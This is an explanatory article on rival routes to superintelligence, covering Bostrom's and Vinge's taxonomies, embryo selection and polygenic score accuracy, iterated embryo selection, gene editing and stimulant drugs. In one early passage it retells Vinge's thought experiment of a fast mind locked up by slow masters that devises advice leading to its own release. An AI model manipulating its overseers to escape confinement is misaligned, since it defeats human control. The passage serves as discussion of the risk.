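# Cognitive enhancement, mind uploading and AI as rival routes to superintelligence

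## What are the routes to superintelligence?

A superintelligence is a hypothetical mind that greatly exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field that matters, from science and engineering to strategy and persuasion. Nobody has built one. Most writers on the subject assume that the first would be a computer program developed from present-day artificial intelligence (AI), and in 2026 AI is far ahead of its rivals. But people have proposed other routes. Biologists might raise human intelligence through genetics or drugs. Neuroscientists might scan a human brain in enough detail to run it as a computer model, which is called whole brain emulation, or mind uploading when the aim is to preserve a particular person. Others have proposed connecting brains to computers, or finding better ways to organise large numbers of ordinary people.

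The usual starting point is *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies*, a 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. According to *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, one of a series of online discussion notes on the book, Bostrom defines superintelligence as any mind that performs far better than humans in "virtually all domains of interest". His earlier short essay, *Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2009), compared it with the best human brains, which is a stricter and more useful test. A chess program that beats every grandmaster fails this test because chess is only one domain. Neither definition restricts what the mind is made of, so a person or a committee could qualify in principle.

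*Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* argues that the book devotes almost no space to what intelligence is and shifts between three conceptions of it. This criticism seems fair, and it matters most for claims about how much more intelligent one mind is than another, which quickly become unreliable, as the IQ scale shows.

### Speed, collective and quality superintelligence

Bostrom distinguishes three ways in which a mind could be superintelligent. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only much faster. An emulation of a competent engineer running a million times faster than the original would get through a year of thinking in about 32 seconds. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, an essay for a NASA symposium, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) used the same ratio. He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think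 a million times more slowly than their prisoner. Over several years of the prisoner's time, or a few minutes of the masters', the prisoner would surely come up with advice that happened to lead to release.

A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects, organised so well that the whole far outperforms any existing system across many general fields. Companies and academic disciplines are already collective intelligences, but not superintelligences. A scientific community of a billion well-coordinated researchers, working on every open problem in medicine at once, might be a superintelligence. This form suits work that people can divide. *Superintelligence 5*, from the same series of notes, gives looking up a fact on the internet as an example of work that doesn't divide well. One person running at ten times normal speed finds the fact in a tenth of the time, whereas ten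 people searching side by side find it only slightly sooner than one.

A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and can do intellectual work that humans in practice cannot. The closest comparison is the gap between people and other animals. Vinge imagined running a dog's mind at very high speed and asked whether a thousand years of dog life would produce any human insight; presumably it would not. He called faster thinking alone "weak superhumanity" and used "strong superhumanity" for a mind that differs from ours as ours differs from a dog's.

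Bostrom argues that the forms of superintelligence differ in what they can do directly, but that each could eventually achieve what the others can because it could build them. A fast mind, for example, could spend subjective centuries designing a better one. Emulation leads most naturally to speed, better organisation to collective ability, and genetic change to quality. If Bostrom is right, whichever form comes first does not limit which can follow.

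### Good and Vinge on the routes

The idea is older than Bostrom's book. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), by the British statistician I. J. Good, defines an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Good argued that because designing machines is one of these activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones still, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.

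Good was responding to B. V. Bowden, who had said on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, because making human brains the usual way is easier. Good agreed that a machine of ordinary ability would be uneconomical, but he thought that anyone who could build one could probably build an ultraintelligent machine for twice the price.

Good's paper also touches on two of the other routes. He estimated that a hundred billion dollars might pay for simulating every neuron in a brain, at ten dollars per artificial neuron, and doubted that anyone would raise the money. Until the machine existed, he expected the best intellectual work to come from people and computers working very closely together. He thought the machine would probably be a large artificial neural network that learned through positive and negative reinforcement from an instructor,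 much as a child is taught. That guess has held up well, but he was wrong to expect the machine within the twentieth century.

Vinge named four ways technology might produce greater-than-human intelligence: computers that become superhumanly intelligent, large networks that do so together with their users, interfaces so intimate that the user counts as superhuman, and biological improvement of the human intellect. He called interfaces and networks "intelligence amplification" and thought this route would be much easier than pure AI because evolution has already solved the hardest design problems in humans. He reasoned that building on a working mind should be easier than first understanding one and then making another. Three decades later the argument looks weaker, because engineers have built very capable AI systems without understanding the brain well, and a working mind that nobody understands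 is also hard to improve.

### Bostrom's five paths

Bostrom's list amounts to Vinge's four routes with whole brain emulation added. He did not think that all five lead equally far.

**Artificial intelligence.** Bostrom expected learning, handling uncertainty and forming concepts to be at the core of a human-level system. Programmers might work from mathematical first principles, or borrow some principles from the brain without copying any individual brain, an approach called neuromorphic AI. They might also rerun something like evolution on computers, though his rough calculation suggested that the computing power needed would be out of reach for a century. A modest "seed" system might then repeatedly improve its own design. He did not think human limits applied to this path, which can lead to superintelligence in the full sense.

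**Whole brain emulation.** Technicians would scan a preserved brain, software would turn the images into a model of its neurons and their connections, and a large computer would run the model. Bostrom wrote in The Conversation in 2014 that this needs very sophisticated technology but no deep theoretical breakthrough. An emulation might begin as an ordinary human mind, but because it runs on a computer, its owners could speed it up, copy it and edit it, so this route can also lead to superintelligence.

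**Biological enhancement.** Better nutrition gives modest gains. Genetic methods might give much larger ones. *SRG 4*, the reading group's notes on this part of the book, singles out iterated embryo selection, which packs many rounds of genetic selection into a single generation, and "spell-checking", which would remove the harmful mutations that human genomes commonly carry. Bostrom thought such methods might produce a population whose average member is more intelligent than anyone who has ever lived. Even that he counted as only a weak form of superintelligence, as *A Visualization of Nick Bostrom’s Superintelligence*, a diagram of the book's argument, records. ("Weak" here concerns how far the ability goes, whereas Vinge's "weak superhumanity" concerns speed.)

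Bostrom considered **brain-computer interfaces** unlikely to produce superintelligence. Implants carry serious medical risks and would struggle to bring in information faster than the eyes already do, and the brain's own processing is probably the bottleneck. One person also could not download another's knowledge directly, because each brain stores concepts in its own way. Vinge had been more hopeful, but he too saw bandwidth as an obstacle. He estimated that a connection through the optic nerve might carry about a megabit per second, and warned that adding a fast channel to the brain would be vastly harder than taking over an existing one.

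**Networks and organisations.** Groups become more capable through better communication, better incentives, less bureaucratic failure and better ways of pooling what their members know. Bostrom allowed that a large enough system, perhaps the internet as a whole, might become superintelligent. Adding people may not be enough, however. In the discussion under *Superintelligence 5*, one participant claimed, based on their own unpublished count, that the number of significant scientific advances per scientist fell a thousandfold or more between 1800 and 2000. Others replied that earlier scientists had already made the easy discoveries. On either explanation, a scientific community's capability does not automatically grow in proportion to its size. Another participant proposed that an organisation could become superintelligent by adding ever better AI, but in that case most of the improvement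 would come from the AI.

### Why Bostrom expected machines to win

Part of Bostrom's argument is that computers have higher physical limits than brains. By his figures in *Superintelligence 5*, electronic components run about ten million times faster than neurons and can exchange signals about two million times faster. Computers can also fill a warehouse because they don't have to fit inside a skull. A digital mind's owners can copy it with its skills intact, edit it without damage and undo the edit. Some digital minds could also share memories directly. *Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015), a review of the book, notes that Bostrom called these advantages "enormous" and defended AI as the most plausible route.

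It is less clear which route would come first. Bostrom thought that emulation and biological enhancement would both probably succeed after enough steady work, while the path to AI was less clear and might involve a sudden jump. The case for AI coming first is that progress on the other routes would help it. Work on emulation would probably produce usable insights about the brain, and so neuromorphic AI, before it produced a faithful copy of anyone, and smarter people would do better computer science. No comparable effect would slow AI down. Even so, Bostrom was more confident that the final product would be a machine than he was about the method. He wrote in The Conversation that several paths should lead to human-level machine intelligence and that nobody knew which would get there first.

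Researchers at the time disagreed about emulation in particular. Bostrom and Vincent Müller asked several groups which approaches might contribute most to human-level machine intelligence, and let them choose more than one. None of the respondents from the hundred most cited authors in AI chose whole brain emulation, but it was chosen by 46% of participants at conferences on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the cognitive work humans do.

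Brundage also collects objections. The economist Robin Hanson argued that intelligence is a name for many separate mental skills, so there is no single place to improve it and no obvious way for one project to race ahead of the world. This is an objection to a sudden explosion more than to any route. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio suggested that intelligence might face exponentially growing complexity, in which case extra hardware would help much less than Bostrom supposed. The same limit would apply to enhanced humans and emulations. Bengio offered this as a guess, and in 2015 nobody could do more than guess.

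The point about ceilings would hold even if AI research stalled, because computers would still be faster and easier to copy than brains, and emulations would share these advantages. The order in which the routes are likely to succeed would need revisiting.

### Reaching superintelligence, or helping someone build it

People who call biological enhancement a "route to superintelligence" can mean two quite different things. They may mean that enhanced people would themselves be superintelligent. Or they may mean that enhanced people would be abler scientists, who would then build a superintelligent machine. Bostrom held a weak version of the first claim and a strong version of the second. In The Conversation he called enhancement an "indirect" path, and said that it would not let people keep up with machines but would bring forward the day when machines overtake them. (He favoured it anyway,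 because he wanted more competent people in charge of the transition.)

The first claim is much more demanding. One participant in the *SRG 4* discussion tested it by replacing "machine" with "person" in Good's definition: an ultraintelligent person could produce still more intelligent people, and an explosion would follow. Those who replied found two gaps. The reworded definition requires superiority in all intellectual activities, but even someone far beyond John von Neumann, the mathematician often cited as the cleverest person of the twentieth century, would lack the time and memory to become expert in every field at once. Outclassing one's own kind also doesn't guarantee the ability to build a successor. A wasp could be a genius among wasps and still be unable to make a simple computer. Each round of human improvement also takes about a generation, while a program can in principle revise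 itself as soon as it has worked out how.

The first claim depends on how far biology can raise intelligence, but the second could hold with only modest gains. A few thousand more researchers as good as the best now living would not amount to a superintelligence, but they might well speed up the work of building one. To assess the second claim, it is enough to know whether modest gains make people better at research, how many people would get them, and whether those people would grow up in time to contribute.

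The same distinction applies to brain implants, which could fail completely as a route to superintelligence and still be useful to the people working on another one. A commenter on the diagram of Bostrom's argument noticed that it has arrows from biological enhancement to AI and emulation but none from brain-computer interfaces, and asked why, since implants that made people smarter should also make them better AI researchers.

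### What an IQ score measures

Estimates of how much enhancement could achieve usually come in IQ points, so it helps to know what a point is. An IQ score expresses a person's rank among people of the same age. Test designers give a large sample of people the same questions, put the results in order, and fit them to a bell curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 15. Someone who scores *z* standard deviations above the mean has an IQ of 100 + 15*z*. About two-thirds of people fall between 85 and 115. Beyond that the numbers thin out fast:

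| IQ | Standard deviations above the mean | Share of people at or above, on the bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| 115 | 1 | 1 in 6 |
| 130 | 2 | 1 in 44 |
| 145 | 3 | 1 in 740 |
| 160 | 4 | 1 in 32,000 |
| 175 | 5 | 1 in 3.5 million |
| 200 | 6.7 | 1 in 76 billion |

In a sample of 2,000 people, about three would have an IQ above 145 and most likely nobody would have one above 160. Past that point, test designers have no one to compare a high scorer with, so they extrapolate scores from the normal curve. An IQ of 200 would mark the top person among 76 billion, roughly nine times the number now alive. Tests also have a maximum score. Vinge suggested in 1993 that a person with a doctorate and a good workstation could probably reach it on any written intelligence test in existence. A superintelligence would get the same score, so the test could not distinguish between them.

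The IQ scale also has no true zero and no fixed unit. Someone with an IQ of 140 is not twice as intelligent as someone with an IQ of 70, and although the steps from 100 to 115 and from 145 to 160 are both one standard deviation, they need not be equal gains in intelligence. For much of the twentieth century, average performance rose by about three points a decade, or one standard deviation every fifty years. Because of this trend, known as the Flynn effect, test designers have had to keep resetting the mean to 100.

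IQ is a reasonable unit for a gain of five or ten points in someone near the middle of the range, and researchers can check the gain with an ordinary test. People who predict an engineered person with an IQ of 300 add up estimated genetic effects and assume that the sum still means something more than thirteen standard deviations above the mean, where there has never been anyone to test.

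## How much could embryo selection and gene editing raise intelligence?

Bostrom expected more from genetics than from any other biological method. Clinics already offer its mildest form, embryo selection, which means testing several embryos made by in vitro fertilisation (IVF) and implanting the one with the preferred genetic prediction. At the accuracy one company now claims, choosing the best of ten embryos would raise a child's expected IQ by about 7 points. Other evidence suggests a gain nearer 2 or 3 points. The much larger figures in this literature, of 50 or 100 points, are for methods that nobody is known to have used in people. A selected child would need decades to grow up and do research, so the usefulness of any of these gains depends heavily on whether AI stays ahead.

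### Polygenic scores

Thousands of genetic variants influence intelligence, nearly all of them very slightly. Most are differences in a single chemical letter of DNA. To find them, researchers run genome-wide association studies, in which they collect DNA and test results from many people and check, for each variant, whether people with more copies of it score slightly higher on average. The samples grew from under 10,000 people in 2008 to over a million a decade later.

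A polygenic score adds up the results. Everyone carries zero, one or two copies of a given variant, so the calculation multiplies the number of copies by the variant's estimated effect and sums over all the variants:

score = (effect 1 × copies 1) + (effect 2 × copies 2) + …

Researchers then rescale the total so that the population average is 0 and the standard deviation is 1. Someone at +1 has a higher genetic prediction than about 84% of people. A score that correlates with test results at 0.4 accounts for only 0.4², or 16%, of the variance between people. The rest comes from variants the score misses, upbringing, errors in the test and chance.

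A score can also predict differences between strangers for reasons that have little to do with the variants' effects in a child's own body. Parents who pass on favourable variants often have more books at home. People tend to marry partners with a similar education, and groups with different ancestry may differ in their schooling as well as their variants. Most of this cancels out when researchers compare siblings, who share their parents and their home. Chance decides which of a parent's two copies of a gene each child inherits, so comparing siblings is close to a randomised experiment. Embryos from one couple are siblings too, so a clinic can use only the part of a score's accuracy that remains when siblings are compared.

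### The gain from choosing the best embryo

Suppose a couple has *n* embryos and implants the one with the highest score. The expected gain over picking an embryo at random is:

gain in IQ points = *m*(*n*) × 0.71 × *b* × 15

Here *m*(*n*) is the average number of standard deviations by which the best of *n* random draws from a bell curve exceeds the mean. For ten draws it is 1.54. The 0.71 is there because embryos from the same parents differ less than unrelated people do. Half of a population's genetic variance lies within families, and the standard deviation is the square root of the variance, so the standard deviation of siblings' scores is √0.5, or 0.71, times the population's. The within-family coefficient *b* is the average difference in ability between siblings, in standard deviations, when their scores differ by one standard deviation; it behaves much like a correlation. Multiplying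 by 15 converts the answer to IQ points.

With ten embryos and a coefficient of 0.45, the average gain across many families is 1.54 × 0.71 × 0.45 × 15, or about 7 IQ points. If siblings' IQs correlate at about 0.5, a randomly chosen sibling would have turned out more intelligent than the selected child roughly three times in ten.

Before anyone had a good score, Shulman and Bostrom (2014) estimated in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* how much selection might raise IQ. They assumed that predicted IQ would vary among a couple's embryos with a standard deviation of 7.5 points, equivalent to a coefficient of 0.71. That figure would hold if genes with simple additive effects accounted for half the variance in IQ and the score captured all of them. This assumes near-perfect prediction, so their results are close to a ceiling. *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016), a blog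 post about the paper, compared the paper's estimated gain of 11.5 points from ten embryos to the difference between a clerical and a professional job. The post predicted that researchers would identify the relevant genes within five to ten years. That time has passed, and the best available coefficient is about 0.45.

The table compares Shulman and Bostrom's figures with those for two coefficients, the company's 0.45 and the 0.15 that psychologists found when they used an older score in British twins.

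| Number of embryos | Best embryo's lead, *m*(*n*) | Gain if *b* = 0.15 | Gain if *b* = 0.45 | Shulman and Bostrom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.9 | 2.7 | 4.2 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 1.9 | 5.6 | 8.7 (from their assumption) |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.5 | 7.4 | 11.5 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 4.0 | 12.0 | 18.8 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 5.2 | 15.5 | 24.3 |

Extra embryos soon stop helping much. Going from five embryos to ten adds about 2 points at a coefficient of 0.45, but a couple would need a thousand embryos to double the gain they had from ten. The eleventh embryo has a 1 in 11 chance of beating the previous ten, while the thousandth has a 1 in 1,000 chance of beating those before it and usually wins by less if it does. A better score increases the gain in proportion to its coefficient, *b*, so tripling *b* triples every gain in the column. Most of the disagreement about embryo selection is therefore about the size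 of *b*.

### How well scores predict differences between siblings

The 0.45 comes from Herasight, a company that sells genetic testing of embryos. In 2026 its researchers published a test of their own score on siblings whose data they had not used to build it. The test covered 4,642 sibling pairs from UK Biobank, a large British health study of volunteers, and 736 pairs of siblings and fraternal twins from the Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development (ABCD) study, which follows American children from age nine or ten.

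UK Biobank measured ability with a 13-question test of verbal and numerical reasoning that takes a few minutes. The polygenic score's coefficient was 0.406 among people in general and 0.355 between siblings, so about 88% of its predictive strength remained within families. In the ABCD study, which used a broader measure built from ten tests, the sibling coefficient was 0.363.

The researchers then corrected for measurement error in the tests. A person's score on a short test varies from one sitting to the next, and this noise makes any predictor look weaker than it is. The standard correction divides the coefficient by the square root of the test's reliability, which is the share of the variance in scores that reflects stable differences. With a reliability of 0.607 for the British test, 0.355 becomes 0.456. Combining the two studies gave 0.448. The correction is appropriate here because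 parents would be selecting for ability rather than luck on a short test. Other estimates were similar. Nearly 30,000 participants took the British test twice, and their results give a reliability of 0.647 and a coefficient of 0.44. A separate analysis that combined several tests into one underlying ability gave about 0.44 in both samples.

The secrecy is a bigger problem than the correction. All the study's authors work for Herasight and own shares in it, and they withheld the algorithm because it underlies a commercial product. All three reviewers first asked for full details. When the authors refused, two reviewers accepted the decision and one strongly recommended rejection. In a note printed with the paper, the editor says that nobody can independently verify the score's reported accuracy, although other findings in the paper can be checked. The editor adds that publication is not an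 endorsement, and discloses that one of the journal's associate editors consults for the company but had no part in handling the paper.

Researchers with no access to the company's score had found much larger losses of predictive strength within families. In 2025 a group of psychologists published results from the Twins Early Development Study, which follows twins born in England and Wales between 1994 and 1996. They used a score based on published data and compared fraternal twins, who are as genetically different as ordinary siblings but the same age. For general cognitive ability in adulthood, the coefficient was 0.30 among unrelated people and 0.15 between twins. The score was about half as predictive between twins at every stage from childhood onwards. The score for adult height kept 87% of its strength in the same twins, so the method itself was not causing the loss.

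The estimates disagree on two points. The first is how strong a score can be, and Herasight may well have a better one than researchers could build from older public data. The second is whether 88% or only about half of a score's strength survives within families. A better algorithm does not obviously explain this second gap, because Herasight also built a score from published data and reports that it kept a similar share of its strength between siblings. The samples may matter. The twins represent their generation fairly well, whereas UK Biobank's volunteers are healthier and better educated than average, which could shrink the differences between families that inflate a score's apparent accuracy. Herasight's researchers argue instead that volunteering makes their sibling estimate too low. The samples also differ in age and in the tests used. An independent group could resolve much of this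 by running Herasight's score on the British twins.

Other researchers doubt that there is much to gain even in principle. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, an essay on embryo testing, cites a large sibling study which estimated that common variants account for 14% of the within-family differences in IQ. The essay treats 14% as an upper limit because no score built from those variants in the usual way could do better. That limit corresponds to a coefficient of 0.37 and a gain of about 6 points from selecting among ten embryos, which the essay compares with the average difference of 8 points between two tests taken by the same person 30 days apart. It puts the accuracy of existing scores at 4.9%, which would yield 3 to 4 points by the same formula.

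This ceiling is surprisingly close to the company's claim. Herasight's sibling coefficient before correction, 0.355, corresponds to 12.6% of the variance, so its score would already capture nine-tenths of the essay's 14% maximum. That maximum may be too low, since it comes from other samples and tests, or the company may have overestimated its score's accuracy. The essay's limit is also uncorrected for test error, and a correction like Herasight's would raise it to about 8 points. The sceptics and the company therefore roughly agree that choosing the best of ten embryos could add a single-digit number of points, but they disagree about whether anyone can deliver that today.

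*Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* also describes an unexplained result from an analysis of IQ in UK Biobank. The analysis separated the direct effects of people's genetic variants from the associations of the same variants in their parents. If variants that help a child directly also help parents provide a good upbringing, the two should be positively correlated, but the researchers found a correlation of −0.59. They suspected that volunteering had distorted the sample, but simulating strong distortion produced a correlation of only −0.26. Errors in the scores that researchers do not yet understand are a more likely explanation than genes that raise intelligence in children but lower it through parents, which few people believe in. A clinic using these scores would be selecting on those errors too.

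### What IVF patients could expect

The formula assumes that the chosen embryo becomes a child, but often it has a chromosomal abnormality, does not survive freezing, fails to implant, or is miscarried. The couple then has to use the second-best or third-best embryo. The independent writer Gwern, in *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, modelled these losses using records from two groups of IVF patients. With the best score available in 2016, ten viable embryos would have given a gain of about 3 points. Accounting for real egg counts and losses reduced the expected gain to 0.39 points in one group and 0.68 in the other. The gain is proportional to the coefficient, so a score with Herasight's claimed accuracy would raise these figures to between 1 and 2 points. Younger couples who chose IVF in order to select embryos would do better than these patients, but the median patient starts with only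 about five embryos.

Scores also tend to predict less well for people of non-European ancestry, because researchers have built most of them from data on people of European descent and the patterns of neighbouring variants they rely on differ between populations. In the ABCD study, Herasight's score kept 89% of its strength among Hispanic children, 66% among African American children and 59% among East Asian American children, though the last group numbered only 136. For an African American couple with ten embryos, the 7-point gain would shrink to about 5.

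A larger supply of eggs would help more than another small improvement in the score. Doctors cannot safely extract many more eggs in one cycle, but they might learn to ripen immature eggs taken from an ovary in the laboratory, or to make eggs from other cells. Gwern thought this could give couples hundreds of embryos to choose from, though costs would rise because a laboratory would have to test each one. At a coefficient of 0.45, choosing the best of 500 embryos would add about 14 IQ points.

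An embryo's score is a sum over 46 chromosomes, and the good and bad ones largely cancel out. In theory, choosing the best chromosomes before they combine would avoid this, and Gwern estimated the gain at about two standard deviations, or 30 IQ points. But reading the DNA of a sperm or egg destroys it, and laboratories cannot assemble one from chosen chromosomes.

### Iterated embryo selection

All these methods choose among the variants that two parents already have. Iterated embryo selection would repeat the choice over many generations in the laboratory, without anyone being born in between. According to MIRI's *New Paper* (2013), a notice from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Carl Shulman had been a research fellow, the institute first described the idea in 2009. Shulman and Bostrom later set out the cycle:

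1. Test a number of embryos and keep those with the highest scores.
2. Take stem cells from the chosen embryos and grow them into eggs and sperm, which should take six months or less.
3. Fertilise the new eggs with the new sperm to make another set of embryos.
4. Repeat until the changes add up to the desired amount, then implant the final embryos.

Iterated embryo selection is more powerful than testing a thousand embryos from one couple because it crosses embryos from different families. One family may have a favourable variant on chromosome 3 and another on chromosome 12, and their descendants can inherit both. Each cross also creates new variation to select from. At six months a cycle, ten cycles would take five years, whereas ten human generations take more than two centuries.

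Shulman and Bostrom's table gives gains of less than 65 points after five cycles of selecting the best embryo in ten, and less than 130 after ten cycles, because returns diminish as the favourable variants become common. These limits also depend on near-perfect prediction. Scaling them to a coefficient of 0.45 gives about 40 and 80 points, still far more than a single round could achieve. This is why MIRI considered iterated selection possibly the only form of intelligence enhancement, apart from whole brain emulation, with effects large enough to change the prospects for safe AI.

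The scaled-down figures are still too high, because a polygenic score becomes less accurate over repeated cycles of selection. Many of the variants in the score have no effect themselves but sit close to one that does, and people usually inherit the two together. Each time a cell makes eggs or sperm, it swaps stretches of DNA between paired chromosomes, and over enough cycles this separates the two variants. Cattle breeders can notice the problem because they measure the calves as they grow up. In iterated selection nobody grows up until the end, so an error in the score could build up through all ten cycles before anyone noticed.

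Selecting repeatedly from a small group also produces inbreeding, which exposes harmful recessive mutations. *Choose the best of your virtual children* quotes two remedies from Shulman and Bostrom, which are to start with many donors or to use part of the selection to remove those mutations. With many donors, however, the children would be less closely related to the couple raising them and more closely related to other children from the same programme. Crossing the final embryos with the couple's cells would restore some of the relationship, but Gwern notes that it would undo most of the gain.

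The main technical obstacle is step 2. In 2016 Katsuhiko Hayashi's group in Japan reported growing mouse stem cells into eggs and breeding fertile mice from them. Human cells have proved harder. In 2024 Mitinori Saitou's group at Kyoto University reported growing human stem cells, in very large numbers, into the immature cells that precede eggs and sperm. Those cells had not yet gone through meiosis, the division that halves the number of chromosomes, so they could not yet be used to make embryos. *Iterated embryo selection*, a reference entry on the effective altruism discussion site EA Forum, gives a median forecast of 2033 from users of the prediction site Metaculus for the first birth from stem-cell-derived eggs or sperm.

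Even that birth would show only that one cycle can work, whereas iterated selection needs cells to go through a dozen or so without accumulating genetic damage or losing the chemical marks on DNA that an embryo needs to develop normally. Gwern guessed that the first optimised embryos might cost between $1 million and $100 million, which would make sense only if a programme spread the cost over many children.

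### Editing many variants at once

Gene editing looks more direct than embryo selection, which relies on chance to produce a good combination of genetic variants. A laboratory would change the DNA itself, most likely with CRISPR, a molecular tool that finds a chosen stretch of DNA and cuts or alters it. The gain would no longer depend on the number of embryos, and the laboratory could introduce variants that neither parent carries.

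The first obstacle to gene editing is that each variant has only a small effect on intelligence. As a rough illustration, suppose that 10,000 variants influence intelligence equally, that each comes in two equally common versions, and that together they account for 35% of the variance in IQ. Changing one copy of one variant would then add about an eighth of a point, and matching the 7-point gain from selecting among ten embryos would take 56 such changes, all made correctly. Real effects are unequal, so starting with the largest would take fewer edits, but a useful gain would still require dozens in the same embryo. Gwern judged that editing at the time could make only a few different changes at once.

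Gene editing also requires knowing which variants cause differences in intelligence. Embryo selection does not, because an embryo that inherits a marker usually inherits the causal variant next to it. Editing only the marker would have no effect. Association studies often narrow an effect down to a region containing dozens of variants without identifying which one is responsible, and if half the guesses were wrong, 56 useful changes would require 112 edits. Bostrom's "spell-checking" of harmful mutations partly avoids this problem. Researchers have better reason to suspect a rare mutation that visibly breaks a gene than a common marker known only to correlate with intelligence.

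Every extra edit adds risk. An editing tool sometimes alters a similar sequence elsewhere in the genome, and such off-target changes can disable a healthy gene. It can also delete or rearrange DNA at the intended site. If the tool is still working after the fertilised egg has divided, the change may end up in only some of the child's cells, which is called mosaicism. Doctors check an embryo by removing a few cells, and those cells may not be typical of the rest. The scientist He Jiankui produced the first gene-edited babies, whose births in China became public in 2018. He had tried to change a single gene to give them resistance to HIV. His own data showed signs of mosaicism, and he failed to reproduce the protective mutation he was trying to copy.

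Editing a variant for intelligence also changes whatever else that variant affects. The evidence on these side effects is mildly reassuring. Herasight's researchers tested their score against 20 psychological traits in the American children. Higher scores went with fewer attention problems and fewer psychotic-like symptoms, and had no significant link with autistic traits. In UK Biobank, higher scores were associated with lower risk for most of the 19 diseases examined, although only the association with high blood pressure was statistically robust within families. The psychological comparisons were between families, however, so better-off homes may explain part of the pattern. They also cover people whose scores are only somewhat above or below average. An embryo with a hundred deliberate changes might have problems that don't appear in that range.

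Several companies want to try anyway. *How to Make Superbabies*, an essay by the co-founder of one of them, lays out a plan for large-scale heritable editing to improve "everything from diabetes risk to intelligence", but technical barriers remain. Two American start-ups announced in 2025, Preventive and Manhattan Genomics, said they would work on preventing inherited disease. Both launched without published results from human embryos. Even complete success at correcting one disease gene would leave most of the problem of raising intelligence unsolved, because a disease gene is a single known target.

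If laboratories could write whole chromosomes from scratch, they would no longer be limited to a few edits. Gwern estimated the cost of a complete synthetic human genome at about $1 billion and thought the method was probably decades away.

### What a shift does to the top of the range

Even a gain of 7 points has a large effect at the top of a bell curve, which is the part that interests people who hope for more outstanding scientists. Out of 100,000 children with an average IQ of 100, about 135 will be above 145. If the average rose to 107 and the spread stayed the same, about 565 would be. The proportion above 160 would rise from 1 in 32,000 to 1 in 4,900.

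Selection slightly narrows the spread of intelligence because it removes the embryos with low scores. At a coefficient of 0.45 and with ten embryos per couple, the standard deviation falls from 15 to about 14.5, which reduces the number above 145 from 565 to around 440. If the gain were 2 points, which is closer to what the British twin results imply, the number would be only about 210.

Counting the people who cross a threshold can also mislead. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* makes this point about obesity. Selection might move someone from just above the diagnostic line to just below it, which would count as a prevented case even though the person's health had hardly changed. Similarly, a child who moves from an IQ of 140 to 147 joins the group above 145, but has changed no more than a child who moves from 95 to 102. Quadrupling the number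 of people above 145 would be a real change in the population, but it wouldn't necessarily quadruple the number of discoveries. Shulman and Bostrom concluded that single-round selection might have significant effects over fifty years, but probably not drastic ones.

The larger estimates depend on extending the polygenic score far beyond that of anyone who has lived. The simple additive model works well within the normal range. In a study of British twins, for example, psychologists found no sign that the relationship between score and ability changed at either end of the range, but the sample didn't include very extreme scores. One extraordinarily tall basketball player had a polygenic score for height more than four standard deviations above the mean, which was unusual enough to publish. At a coefficient of 0.45, a cognitive score four standard deviations above the mean predicts an extra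 27 IQ points. A gain of 100 points would need a score almost 15 standard deviations above the mean.

Nobody knows what a brain with a score of +15 would be like. The additive model can be extended to any score, however absurd. With the 10,000 equal variants of the editing example, a person who had the favourable version of every one would have an IQ of about 1,350. Long before that, adding more favourable variants would presumably stop helping, or some other part of the body would fail to keep up. Animal breeding gives reasons for both hope and caution. Modern meat chickens grow several times as fast as those of the 1950s, far outside the range of the flocks that breeders started with, but many develop leg and heart problems because of their weight.

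## Can adults be made much more intelligent?

Nothing now available makes an adult much more intelligent. Stimulant drugs slightly improve some kinds of memory and attention in healthy people for a few hours. Gene editing in the living brain and dense brain implants might do more, but both are a long way from working.

Researchers keep looking for a way to enhance adults because it would avoid the wait for an enhanced child to become a working researcher. One commenter on the EA Forum post *New cause area human intelligence amplification* put that wait at 20 to 25 years or more. Because AI is so far ahead, a method that worked on today's scientists would be worth much more than an equally strong one for embryos, but there is also little time to develop it.

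In *Cognitive Enhancement*, Bostrom and Sandberg (2009) reviewed the field when most of these methods were new. They listed several families of memory drugs, cited evidence that the stimulant modafinil improved working memory in healthy volunteers, and said that the food supplement creatine appeared to improve cognitive performance overall. They expected many techniques to prove less effective than their promoters claimed, but thought it very likely that at least some worked and that future advances would produce "an increasingly potent toolbox". Their caution about promoters' claims has since proved more accurate for drugs than their optimism about future advances.

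### Stimulants in healthy adults

Three prescription drugs attract most of the interest: modafinil, prescribed for narcolepsy, and methylphenidate (sold as Ritalin) and dextroamphetamine, both prescribed mainly for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. *How effective are pharmaceuticals for cognitive enhancement in healthy adults?* (Roberts, Jones and colleagues, 2020) pooled 47 studies that compared a dose of one of these drugs with a placebo in healthy people who were not short of sleep. It divided each difference in average score by the standard deviation of the scores, to put results from different tests on one scale. By convention, 0.2 on this scale is a small effect, 0.5 a moderate one and 0.8 a large one.

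| Drug and type of test | Effect in standard deviations | Where an average person would score on the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Modafinil, all tests | 0.12 | 55th percentile |
| Modafinil, updating what is held in memory | 0.28 | 61st |
| Methylphenidate, all tests | 0.21 | 58th |
| Methylphenidate, recall | 0.43 | 67th |
| Methylphenidate, sustained attention | 0.42 | 66th |
| Methylphenidate, holding back a wrong response | 0.27 | 61st |
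| Dextroamphetamine, all tests | no significant effect | – |

These figures come from conditions that favour the drugs. Where a study offered a choice, Roberts and colleagues took the highest dose, the time of testing closest to the drug's peak in the blood, and the hardest version of the task. Using the hardest version partly answers an objection in PsyPost's *Modafinil the smart drug leading the charge towards a future of neuroenhancement* (2015), written by researchers who had just reviewed the modafinil trials. They argued that healthy people do so well on simple tests that they have little room to improve, and that the drug's benefits look stronger once this is taken into account. The hardest version of an easy test may still be easy, so some benefit could remain hidden. A larger gap in the evidence is that Roberts and colleagues had to leave out 22 further papers, which did not report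 the necessary numbers.

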